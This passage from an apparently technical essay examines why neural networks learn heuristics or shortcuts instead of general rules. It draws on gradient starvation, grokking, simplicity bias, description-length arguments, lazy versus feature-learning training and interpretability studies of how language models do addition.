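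Two other experiments used features that mislead at test time. In one, the network had to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour of the digit agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training examples but in only 10% of the test examples. Spectral decoupling raised test accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images. The network still used colour, but colour affected its output less, so the shape of the digit could outweigh it. In the other, on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, the method raised accuracy on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training set, from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell by three percentage points. For the digits, Pezeshki and colleagues chose the settings using data from the test condition, so the result shows that the network could learn to use shape, but not that an engineer without such data would have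 found settings that worked.

The starved features in these experiments are input properties that a network could easily detect. A general algorithm is probably at a greater disadvantage, because its parts often have little effect on the loss even before other rules have shrunk the gradient.

### Never learned, or never removed

Pezeshki and colleagues discuss a network that learns from a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move. The network can get a perfect training score either by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. They argue that learning to follow the arrows is harmful only because the network then never learns chess.

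Even a network that learned chess might keep following arrows. Saying that heuristics persist can mean either that a better rule never forms or that old rules never go away, and these two claims need different evidence.

Neither claim holds in general, because in grokking the circle procedure forms when the training loss is already close to zero, and weight decay then removes the stored answers. An old rule can also disappear without weight decay if it introduces errors. But a redundant heuristic that agrees with the better rule on every training example introduces no errors, so it can survive if its weights add little to the weight decay penalty.

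Language models do drop some heuristics. Nikankin and colleagues compared earlier versions of Pythia-6.9B with the final one. At each stage, the heuristic neurons still present in the final version accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution to arithmetic. The others gradually became unimportant. This is some evidence against the claim that models never discard old rules, though the replacements were also heuristics.

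### What still changes a network at low loss

Weight decay does not fade as the loss falls, since its pull on a weight is proportional to the weight. In a model with a single weight equal to the margin and a decay coefficient of 0.001, this pull balances the push from the loss gradient at a margin of about 5.2. The push is then about 0.005, a hundred times its value at a margin of 10, so weight decay preserves some signal for new rules. But it pulls each weight towards zero separately and does nothing to bring two similar rules together. It can replace several rules with a shared one only once the shared one has begun to form. Even then, it may spread the output among them, depending on the conditions that govern circuit efficiency. In the crescent experiment, where the network had no curved boundary to build on, weight decay made no difference.

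Without weight decay, margins keep growing. Most of the remaining gradient comes from the examples with the smallest margins, where the existing rules are weakest, so training mainly strengthens whatever helps on those examples. That may be a general rule or another narrow one. In Lyu and Li's theorem, the overall norm of the weights grows without limit, so an old rule's share of the output can fall even if its weights don't shrink.

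Small batches add noise to the gradient. When a network fits every example confidently, this noise shrinks along with the gradient itself. In a language model the noise persists, because much of the next text is unpredictable. Noise can slowly weaken a rule that no longer affects the loss, but it can also favour overlapping rules, which are robust to disturbance. I don't expect either effect to build a shared rule.

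Limited capacity is a more direct reason to merge heuristics, because the freed weights could reduce the loss on another task. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives this as the reason the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses the same mechanism to add numbers, months and weekdays. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the paper examined only one model, of one size. Gradient descent also cannot free weights in advance for a later use, because each small step towards the merged rule has to lower the loss, or at least not raise it.

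Finally, the examples that the heuristics still get wrong can supply most of the push on the weights. If 999 examples have a margin of 10 and one has a margin of 0, the exception contributes a push of 0.5, about eleven times as much as all the others together. Whether this produces a general rule or a set of patches depends on what the failures have in common. If one rule would fix a hundred different failures, its weights receive a push from all hundred, while a patch for one failure receives a push only from that one. If the failures have nothing in common, only patches can help. Either way, the correction acts only where the old heuristics fail, so they stay in place elsewhere.

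### Arithmetic in language models

Addition is a good test of all this, because a compact algorithm certainly exists: add the digits column by column and carry. Nikankin and colleagues' claim that language models use a "bag of heuristics" instead relies on activation patching, which works as follows for the prompt "226 − 68 =":

1. Run the model on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", and record its internal activity.
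2. Run it on the original prompt, but replace the activity of one component with the recorded activity.
3. Measure how far the model's probabilities shift from 158, the original answer, towards 38, the answer to the other prompt.

Only a few attention heads mattered, and they copied the numbers and the operator to the final position. Neurons in the middle and late layers then produced the answer. When the researchers kept this circuit and replaced everything else with its average activity, the circuit retained 96% of the model's performance, measured by the logit of the right answer. They then plotted which pairs of numbers activated each important neuron and compared the pattern with a list of simple rules. They counted a neuron as a heuristic if its pattern overlapped with a rule by more than 60%. About 45% of the neurons that were important for each operation were important only for that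 operation.

The model's errors seem to come more from poorly calibrated contributions from heuristic neurons than from missing rules. The prompts it got wrong had more applicable heuristic neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons' combined boost to the correct answer was slightly smaller.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three similar models and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. This helix combines a straight line with circles on which the number's position repeats every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices of the two numbers to the last position. Layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers convert this into an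 answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this process with the Clock, the angle-adding procedure from modular addition.

They tested the account by replacing the model's internal state with a fitted nine-component helix. At some layers, the helix for a + b preserved the answer better than a general-purpose summary with 27 components. They also fitted helix-based formulas to the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons and switched off the rest. The model then did about 75% as well as it did with those neurons' real inputs.

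Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how GPT-J turns two helices into one, which is the central step in their account, and they concede that the Clock may be one of several methods. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

The models' accuracy also limits how much vanishing gradients can explain. On the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, Llama3.1-8B scored 98.0%, but GPT-J scored 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. The last two still made many errors that could have driven training towards a better rule. If they lacked an exact algorithm, low loss on these sums was probably not the reason. More likely, arithmetic was too rare in their training text, or the algorithm was too hard to reach in small steps.

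Researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59 found parallel paths. One path estimates that the sum is near 92, while another uses a memorised table to work out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Together they give 95. Kumar and colleagues cite the estimate as a heuristic used in place of a proper algorithm. But the table entry for 6 and 9 also becomes active where there is no plus sign, as when the model predicts the end time of a measurement in an astronomical table or the year in a journal citation.

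### One mechanism or several?

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on whether these accounts conflict. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and later converts 14 to February. It does not move six places round a circle, even though its representations of the months form one.

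They showed this by moving internal states between prompts. The state from "6 + 8 =", inserted into a question about months, made the model answer February. The state from the August question, inserted into a sum, made it answer 14. In 63% of the insertions from questions the model got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the state contained the correct sum, so in those cases the mistake came in the conversion to a month.

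Switching off 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group calculates the sum's position on a circle with that group's period.

Individually, many of these neurons look like Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and another when both numbers are even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only these two neurons, the model put more probability on neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. The parity and last-digit rules that helped to pick out 61 as the answer to 27 + 34 are equivalent to circles with periods of 2 and 10.

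A calculation shows how such rules add up to an answer. Every circle has equal weight, and each candidate answer's score is the sum of its cosines, as in the circle procedure for modular addition. With periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the right answer scores 4, an answer that is off by one scores 1.1 and an answer that is off by ten scores 3.8. The largest circle gives a rough size but barely separates neighbours, while the smaller ones fix the last digit. The division is similar in Claude. Adding periods of 20 and 50 raises the right answer's score to 6, and no wrong answer less than 100 away scores above 3.5. An answer exactly 100 too high also scores 6, which would explain why Feucht and colleagues found that the state from the August question raised the probability of 114 as well as 14.

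For the addition of small numbers, the accounts mostly describe one mechanism at two levels. Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons respond to, and the later work describes a formula that many of those neurons share. Measured by description length, this part of the model is closer to a general algorithm than to a bag of heuristics, because each group of neurons repeats the same calculation with a different period.

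Some disagreement remains, because Nikankin and colleagues call the heuristics unrelated and consider circles only part of a more complex mechanism. They also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, with numbers up to 1,000. Kantamneni and Tegmark's results support some of this caution, since the helix did worse than a general-purpose summary on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. No comparable formula covers those tasks, so a bag of heuristics may still be the right description there.

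Llama's addition circuit can fairly be called general, but *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) overstates its reliability in calling it a "truly general and reliable algorithm". The model got 18% of questions about months wrong even when the number of months to add was no more than twelve. Feucht and colleagues also studied only addition in a single model, and they had to amplify the circles tenfold to steer its answers, which suggests that other parts of the network contribute too.

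### Fractured representations

Kumar and colleagues take the more general view that conventional training tends to produce fractured networks like the one they trained to draw a skull. They add that such networks are entangled, meaning that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. Their main evidence is the contrast between the network they trained and the one bred on Picbreeder.

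They attribute the difference between the bred and trained networks largely to the order of learning. Among the ancestors of the bred skull, left-right symmetry appeared long before anything that looked like a skull. Later images inherited it, so one mechanism could serve both sides. Gradient descent trained directly on the target image and fitted the two sides separately. In the trained network, none of the 12 layers before the output shows a symmetric design. Once both sides are right, no error remains that would lead training to replace the separate solutions with a shared one.

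They suggest that language models face the same difficulty, because they encounter arithmetic and calculus at the same time. The model needs arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic reliably, so it may develop a separate set of arithmetic rules for calculus. As behavioural evidence, they cite answers from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 instead of 9 in all three.

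I find this evidence weak. A wrong answer in one context doesn't prove that the model uses a separate mechanism there. Llama often had the correct sum and then named the wrong month, and GPT-3 might similarly have had one way of adding but failed to feed it the right numbers. Feucht and colleagues' main result also goes against the simplest form of the hypothesis, since it shows one mechanism doing the adding in four contexts. But it doesn't show that training merged separate rules into that mechanism. Llama may have learned to add numbers first and then applied that ability to calendar months, without ever having had separate rules. That would support Kumar and colleagues' emphasis on order.

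The skull comparison has limits, most of which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. The bred networks came from an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT, which starts with small networks and adds neurons and connections as it goes, whereas gradient descent adjusted the weights of a fixed network. The growing structure might therefore explain the difference better than the absence of a fixed goal. However, when researchers in an earlier experiment used NEAT to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets, it produced much larger networks than the originals, which is evidence against that explanation. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that a network trained by gradient descent on very many skulls might eventually represent their symmetry only once, but they did not test this.

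Two papers from 2026 weaken the contrast between breeding and training. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* repeated Picbreeder with AI models instead of people choosing the images. The resulting networks were much less fractured than those trained by gradient descent, but they had no separate controls for features such as the mouth or the eyes. The paper notes that this comparison also fails to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the style of search. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* reports that networks can form reusable parts without breeding, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection densities.

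Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity, and rewarded the main network for activity that was easy to reconstruct. On a picture of a butterfly, the main network's internal patterns followed the symmetry of the wings much more closely than after ordinary training. They also tested the method on division modulo 97, where a transformer with weight decay alone fitted its training data in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to generalise. With the best version of the extra objective, the median network generalised in about a twelfth of the steps. Without weight decay, the method could cut the steps more than a hundredfold. These figures exclude the work of training the second network.

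This fits the idea that low loss leaves too little signal, because the extra objective keeps changing the network after the task loss has almost vanished. It also shows that gradient descent can find more regular solutions than it usually does, without open-ended search. In the division task, however, the general rule only had to replace stored answers, not heuristics that worked.

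## When the simplest solution is a shortcut

A network may keep a heuristic because the gradient fades, but also because the heuristic may be the simplest solution. Premise C2, that a general procedure is simpler than its rivals, is plausible when the rival is a table of stored answers or a long list of rules, but a single crude rule can be simpler still. If grass appears in every photograph of a cow and in no others, looking for grass is easier than recognising a cow and fits the photographs just as well.

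*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that works on new examples of the same kind as the training data but fails when conditions change. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate.

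"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images of this kind but fell to chance when position no longer matched the object, so it had learned positions instead of shapes. Both rules fit every training image, so nothing in the data favours shape. Whether a rule counts as general therefore depends on which inputs it must handle beyond the training data.

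### One simple feature against 249 complex ones

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* how strong the preference for a simple feature can be. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between two classes. A linear feature needs one piece, because positive values belong to one class and negative values to the other. A five-band feature needs four, because the classes alternate across five bands of the number line.

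Shah and colleagues trained networks on examples with one linear feature and 249 complex, five-band features, any of which was enough to identify the class. To find out which features a network used, they shuffled feature values among the examples. Shuffling all 249 complex features made no difference to how well the network separated the classes, while shuffling the linear one reduced its performance to chance. Yet when they removed the linear feature from such datasets, networks trained on the same number of examples reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones.

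The result was the same for collages that paired a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or truck. Four kinds of image network used only the digit, although one of them classified 95.4% of the vehicles correctly when trained on them alone.

The networks relied on the simple feature even when it was less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature was right 95% of the time, while each of the complex, seven-band features was always right. The networks still used only the simple one and got about 95% of new examples right. They got 98% to 99.9% of the training examples right, so they must have memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning an exact rule. Shah and colleagues tried different combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, but none stopped the networks from relying on the simple feature.

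Later work shows that networks often learn the complex feature if the simple one sometimes fails. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) repeated the collage experiment with digits that disagreed with the label in 1% or 5% of the training images. A simple classifier trained on the network's final internal features could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone.

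They also examined networks trained to tell landbirds from waterbirds on images where 95% of the backgrounds matched the bird. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 73.8%, but rose to 93.7% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The logits for a full image were approximately the sum of the logits for the background alone and the bird alone, so the shortcut and the better rule both contributed to the output. These networks were pretrained on a large general collection of photographs, which may be where they learned to recognise birds.

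The collage result has held up when the correlation is perfect. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) found that a four-layer network still relied entirely on the digit, even with Muon, a recent optimiser that strengthens the weaker directions of each update. Yunis then trained the network repeatedly from scratch, each time preventing its weights from using the strongest input patterns of earlier rounds. After enough rounds, the network did use the photographs. Exchanging cars for trucks, which had previously made almost no difference, now caused errors on more than 60% of test images.

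Closer testing can show that a network relies less on a supposed shortcut than earlier results suggested. Geirhos and colleagues cite evidence that image networks rely on texture and label a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, but only 28% when they scrambled local shapes.

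### How many examples an exact rule needs

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use the two-part code to predict when a network will give up a shortcut. They suppose that a learner picks the rule with the smallest value of

bits for the rule + N × excess bits per example,

where N is the number of training examples. The excess is how many more bits it takes to record a label with the rule's predictions than with the best possible predictions. The trade-off resembles the one in the free energy, except that the cost of complexity stays fixed instead of growing with log N.

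Suppose that a shortcut costs 100 bits and has an excess of 0.1 bits per example, while an exact rule costs 5,000 bits and has no excess:

| Examples | Total for the shortcut | Total for the exact rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 5,000 |
| 49,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,100 | 5,000 |

The crossover equals the difference in rule bits divided by the difference in excess, here 4,900/0.1 = 49,000 examples. A shortcut that is right 95% of the time has an excess of about 0.29 bits, so the crossover would fall to about 17,000 examples. At 99%, the excess is 0.08 bits and the crossover is about 61,000 examples. A shortcut that is always right on the training data has no excess, so no amount of similar data would make the exact rule worthwhile. This fits the contrast between perfect and imperfect correlations in the collage experiments.

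To estimate how many bits are needed to encode a rule, Marty and colleagues train networks on growing sets of examples in which only one feature carries information. At each size, they measure how much worse the network predicts the next batch than the fully trained network does. They add up these differences to get the estimate, so a rule that a network learns from a few examples needs few bits.

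This helps explain why Shah's networks ignored exact rules they could have learned. The noisy feature carried no information about the class in a tenth of the examples, which is an excess of 0.1 bits per example, as in the table. While a network is still guessing between two classes, its loss is about one bit per example, so a 5,000-bit rule takes at least about 5,000 examples to learn. From somewhere above 5,000 examples up to 49,000, a network could learn the exact rule if there were no shortcut, but when both are available, the shortcut takes fewer bits in total. The match is only qualitative, because Shah and colleagues did not measure the rules and their errors in bits.

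The way the theory estimates complexity also limits what it can establish. A short program can compute parity, but parity would count as complex here because networks need many examples to learn it. Successful predictions would therefore show that networks trade accuracy against ease of learning, which is a weaker claim than that they prefer short programs.

### Too little data and too much

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a small network that had to sort images of handwritten digits into those below 5 and the rest. The images came from two sources, which they call environments. In the first, digits below 5 were green and the rest were red, and in the second the colours were reversed.

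In the first scenario, three quarters of the images came from the first environment, so colour alone gave the right answer 75% of the time. The digit's shape always gave the right answer but was harder to learn. The networks relied on colour when trained on few images and, in a familiar pattern, switched to shape when given more data. The switch happened at about the dataset size the theory predicted.

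The second scenario reverses the effect of more data. The two environments were equally common, so colour alone did not predict the label. Marty and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels at random, which limited a rule based on shape to 85% accuracy. They also added a watermark to each image, a column of 32 black or white pixels in one of 50 patterns specific to its environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment and use it to interpret the colour. It could then get every label right, including the flipped ones, because the colours depended on the labels after flipping.

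The networks relied on shape most at intermediate dataset sizes. With more data, they relied on the watermarks and colours instead, a rule that fits the training environments better but would fail on images with unfamiliar watermarks. Under the theory, ignoring the watermarks adds about 0.61 bits per example, and with enough examples the total exceeds the bits needed to memorise 100 patterns.

There can therefore be both a minimum and a maximum dataset size for which a general rule is the best choice. Suppose a third rule takes 50,000 bits to describe and saves 0.05 bits per example compared with the 5,000-bit rule, because it also predicts quirks of the training environments. The third rule gives a shorter total description beyond 45,000/0.05 = 900,000 examples. If the 5,000-bit rule overtakes the shortcut at 49,000 examples, it is the best choice only between 49,000 and 900,000. The transformers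 that learned ridge regression and later specialised in their training tasks went through a similar change.

The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976 across many versions of the task. Noisier colours made networks stop using colour sooner, and a larger set of watermarks kept them using shape for longer. However, the change was gradual, and networks near the crossover used both features, whereas the theory considers only rules that use one or the other. The upper limit also assumes that the extra data come from the same environments. Data from many new environments, each with its own watermarks, would make the memorised rule more complex too.

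### Easy to extract or short to describe

A feature can be easy for a network to use without having a short description. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built inputs from two hidden features and amplified one to make it more available. In other tests, they made a feature less available by passing it through random nonlinear layers, which the network had to undo.

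Networks preferred the less predictive feature when it was amplified enough. When that feature was right 85% of the time and the other 90%, and the less predictive one was 64 times as strong, deeper networks showed a larger bias towards it. Linear networks showed little bias. When neither feature is perfect, a linear model has a single best way to weight them, whatever their scale, and training can find it. In gradient starvation, by contrast, both features fit perfectly, so no errors remain to correct the weighting.

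Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule for which feature has more influence in a very wide two-layer ReLU network. It is the feature with the larger score, where the score is the feature's amplification times how many standard deviations its class averages are from zero. That distance is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time. So under this rule, the network is more sensitive to the second feature if it is amplified about a quarter more than the first.

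Size has the same effect in images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours each indicated the class, and an image network relied more on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. Covering parts of the background in the bird photographs, or removing its colour, made networks better at recognising birds in the wrong surroundings. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, so the two properties are not fully independent in practice.

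Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, give a case where the shortest rule is not the most available one. They added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that gave away the digit. A table of ten positions is far shorter than any procedure for reading handwriting. But when the pixel was fairly faint, networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent relied mainly on the handwriting, while networks trained with Muon ended up relying more on the pixel. As the pixel became brighter, gradient descent lost its advantage and Muon did better. Brightening a pixel barely changes the length of the rule that uses it, so rule length cannot explain the change.

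The same paper shows that this preference for strong features, which can produce shortcuts, can also lead a network to a general rule. A linear network had to translate four numbers from seven input codes to seven output channels, but it saw only 14 of the 49 pairings in training. Gradient descent found the structure common to all the pairings and got the other 35 right. A simplified version of Muon, which learns strong and weak patterns at the same rate, fitted the 14 but failed on the rest.

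### Changing what the network finds simple

The nonlinear function inside each neuron affects which solutions a network learns easily. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for better functions than ReLU. They defined each candidate by the heights of about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed candidate, and an outer loop adjusted the heights to improve accuracy on held-out data. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output rises and falls along straight lines between training examples.

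The search found almost no activation function better than ReLU for classifying images, and when it started from ReLU it arrived at a common smooth variant. When the same networks had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a 7, the new activation functions gave clearly higher accuracy and the more complex networks did better. On 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, new activation functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees. Teney and colleagues conclude that ReLU's bias towards smooth, simple functions suits images but not every task.

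For addition modulo 27, the search produced a wave similar to a sine, and networks that used it generalised about ten times faster than ReLU networks, with almost no grokking delay. The circle procedure needs sines and cosines, which a ReLU network has to build from straight pieces. Modular addition has a short formula, but its output rises and falls repeatedly as the inputs increase, so it is not simple in the sense that ReLU networks favour. However, the outer loop had used held-out sums to choose the wave, so part of the solution was already in the network before training. Some of these networks also lost accuracy again with longer training, while the ReLU networks did not.

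They also trained networks on collages with ten classes, where a ReLU network relied on the digits and did no better than chance on the photographs. With an activation function chosen for accuracy on the photographs, the network relied more on them early in training, but it was still less accurate on them than a network trained on photographs alone. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digits, which were easier to learn.

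### When simple means general

The two-part code counts the bits needed to describe a rule plus the bits needed to describe the data given that rule. A learner that minimises this total picks the general rule only if no shorter rule saves more bits than it adds to the description of the data. Addition modulo 113 easily meets this condition because its formula is so short that no cruder rule could save many bits. But when most photographs of cows show grass, or a digit's colour usually matches its label, a shorter rule based on the grass or the colour fits nearly as well, so the same preference for simplicity selects a heuristic.

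For arithmetic in a language model, the shortest description could use either heuristics or an exact algorithm, depending on the amount of training text. Suppose that a set of heuristics takes 4,900 fewer bits to describe than the algorithm but needs 0.1 more bits to encode each answer, and that one token in a million is the answer to a sum. The algorithm then gives the shorter total description after 49,000 sums, or 49 billion tokens of text. If better heuristics of the same length need only 0.01 extra bits per answer, the threshold rises to 490 billion tokens. Good heuristics therefore delay the switch to the general algorithm even in a learner that always chooses the shortest description.

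## Lazy and feature-learning training

How easily a network finds a rule depends partly on its features, the quantities that its hidden neurons compute from the input. In lazy training, these features hardly change, and the network mostly reweights those its random starting weights already provide. In rich training, also called feature learning, the features change. The circle procedure for modular addition needs neurons tuned to particular frequencies, which random weights don't supply, so lazy training should struggle to find it.

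### When a network behaves like its linear approximation

Write w₀ for the starting weights and f(w, x) for the network's output on an input x. While the weights w stay close to w₀,

f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀),

where ∇f(w₀, x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight. The right-hand side is linear in the weights, though it can still be a complicated function of x. Every network stays close to this approximation at first. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define lazy training as the case in which the network stays close to it until training stops.

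The approximation has a fixed kernel, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which measures similarity between inputs. It is defined as K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′), and it determines how much a training step on x changes the output on x′. The starting weights therefore determine how a network in lazy training generalises from one example to another, whereas in rich training the kernel changes as the network learns.

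*Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-line network to show what determines whether training is lazy or feature-learning. With two hidden units, the network is f(x) = αx(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂), where α scales the output. Suppose a₁, b₁ and a₂ start at s and b₂ starts at −s, so the output is initially zero, and the target is f(x) = x. Training multiplies the first unit's weights by a factor g and divides the second's by g, until αs²(g² − 1/g²) = 1. The kernel is proportional to the sum of the squared weights.

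| Starting size s | Output scale α | Final size, first unit | Final size, second unit | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 50-fold |
| 10 | 1 | 10.025 | 9.975 | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 0.10025 | 0.09975 | 0.001% |

The first row is rich training and the other two are lazy. Multiplying the output by 10,000 has the same effect as multiplying the starting weights by 100, because either change lets tiny weight adjustments reach the target. Chizat and colleagues give a general test for squared error. It multiplies the output's distance from the target by the output's curvature in the weights, then divides by the output's squared gradient. Training is lazy if the result is far below 1. Here it is 1/(4αs²), which is 25 in the first row and 0.0025 in the others.

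Extra width also makes networks lazier under common scalings, because when there are many units, each needs to change only a little. But *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) points out that even infinitely wide networks can learn features if their outputs and weights are scaled differently.

When several rules fit the data, the regime affects which one the model learns. Suppose the model has three inputs, each with its own four weights, and sees a single example with inputs 2, 1 and 1 and the answer 2. With s = 10, it learns coefficients of 0.67, 0.33 and 0.33. With s = 0.01, it learns 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01, because growth compounds and the coefficient of the largest input outgrows the others. The second rule is simpler in that it relies almost entirely on one input, but nothing in the data shows that this rule is correct.

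### Grokking as a late change of features

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that grokking happens when a network fits its training data lazily at first and learns features later. They tested this on a polynomial equal to half the square of a weighted sum of its inputs. With 100 inputs, a general quadratic formula has 5,050 coefficients, but this one needs only the 100 weights in the sum.

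Each hidden unit of the network takes a weighted sum h of the inputs and outputs h + εh²/2. The constant ε controls how well the initial kernel suits quadratic functions. A fixed kernel needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn the target, while networks that learn features need only about D. For D = 100 and ε = 0.5, that is 10,000 examples compared with 100, ignoring constants. With a training set between those sizes, the network can generalise only by changing its features.

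With plain gradient descent and no weight decay, the training loss fell first while the test loss rose, because the network was fitting the data partly with a linear function. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs, the network's weights began to align with the right sum and the test loss fell. The weight norm increased during training. Raising the output scale α lengthened the delay between the fall in training loss and the fall in test loss, and a small enough α removed it. A smaller ε also lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because the initial features were poor and the network had to learn better ones.

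Changing α alone also removed grokking in the one-layer transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues conclude that large starting weights delay generalisation because they make training lazy. This complements the efficiency account, which assumes that the general circuit is slower to learn. Their theory doesn't predict exactly how many examples or how much time the transition takes.

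The late switch that Lyu and colleagues proved for networks with large starting weights is also a change from lazy to rich training. If the starting weights are scaled up by a factor c and the weight decay strength is λ, the switch happens at about time (ln c)/λ. Until just before then, weight decay shrinks the weights but hardly changes their direction, so the network makes the same predictions as a fixed-kernel method. After that, the weights are too small for tiny changes of direction to fit the data, so the network has to change its features and reaches a different solution.

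Lyu and colleagues illustrated this by training a model on 5% of the entries in a 97 × 97 multiplication table. A rule for the whole table needs only 97 numbers. In the lazy phase, the theory predicts that the model fits the training entries and puts zero in the others, except where the mirror-image entry was in the training data. The model fitted its training data in about ten steps, but the test loss dropped only after about a million. With c = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives about 230,000 steps, so it predicts the delay only loosely. Without weight decay, networks trained on modular addition still generalised eventually, but without a sharp transition.

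### What a fixed kernel needs for modular addition

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) asked whether a network could learn modular addition while staying in the lazy regime. They proved that a broad class of fixed-kernel methods has a large squared error unless trained on at least a constant fraction of all p² pairs, where p is the modulus. Networks that fit the data with a nearly maximal margin, relative to their largest weight, can generalise from about p^(5/3) pairs. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this is p^(−1/3) of all pairs, or about 21% for p = 113 and 1% for p near a million.

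The limit on kernels comes from a symmetry. The network receives each number as a separate on-off input, and its random starting weights treat all the numbers alike. Before training, it has no information that 5 is next to 6, so the true addition table is exactly as hard to learn as one with shuffled labels. A fixed kernel trained on n examples can combine only n functions, which are too few to fit all the shuffled tables.

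The theorem doesn't specify the constant fraction, so it doesn't establish whether a fixed kernel would fail with 30% of the pairs modulo 113. A large squared error also doesn't guarantee wrong answers, because the right answer could still get the highest score. Mohamadi and colleagues leave that question open. Their measurements of two-layer networks are more direct evidence. The kernel changed very little before the network fitted its training data and drastically afterwards. Smaller starting weights could close the gap between training and test accuracy, although training became harder.

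The symmetry argument also shows that lazy training would be sufficient if the kernel already had the right features. The theorem doesn't apply to a kernel built from sines and cosines of the right frequencies, because such a kernel doesn't treat all relabellings alike. An ordinary network has to learn these features, and in these experiments it did so through rich training.

*Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) reports a similar contrast in networks trained to decide whether two symbols are the same, a task without arithmetic. Rich networks developed neurons whose weights for the two symbols pointed in the same or opposite directions, and reached the best possible accuracy after training on enough different symbols. Lazy networks relied on statistical associations and needed far more data.

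### Rich training also learns shortcuts and separate skills

A network that learns features may not learn the right ones. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer networks on points in a plane. One class formed a cluster on the left, and the other formed two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes bends and depends on both coordinates. With small starting weights and gradient descent, all the neurons turned towards the horizontal axis. The network learned features, but they gave a straight boundary that ignored the vertical coordinate.

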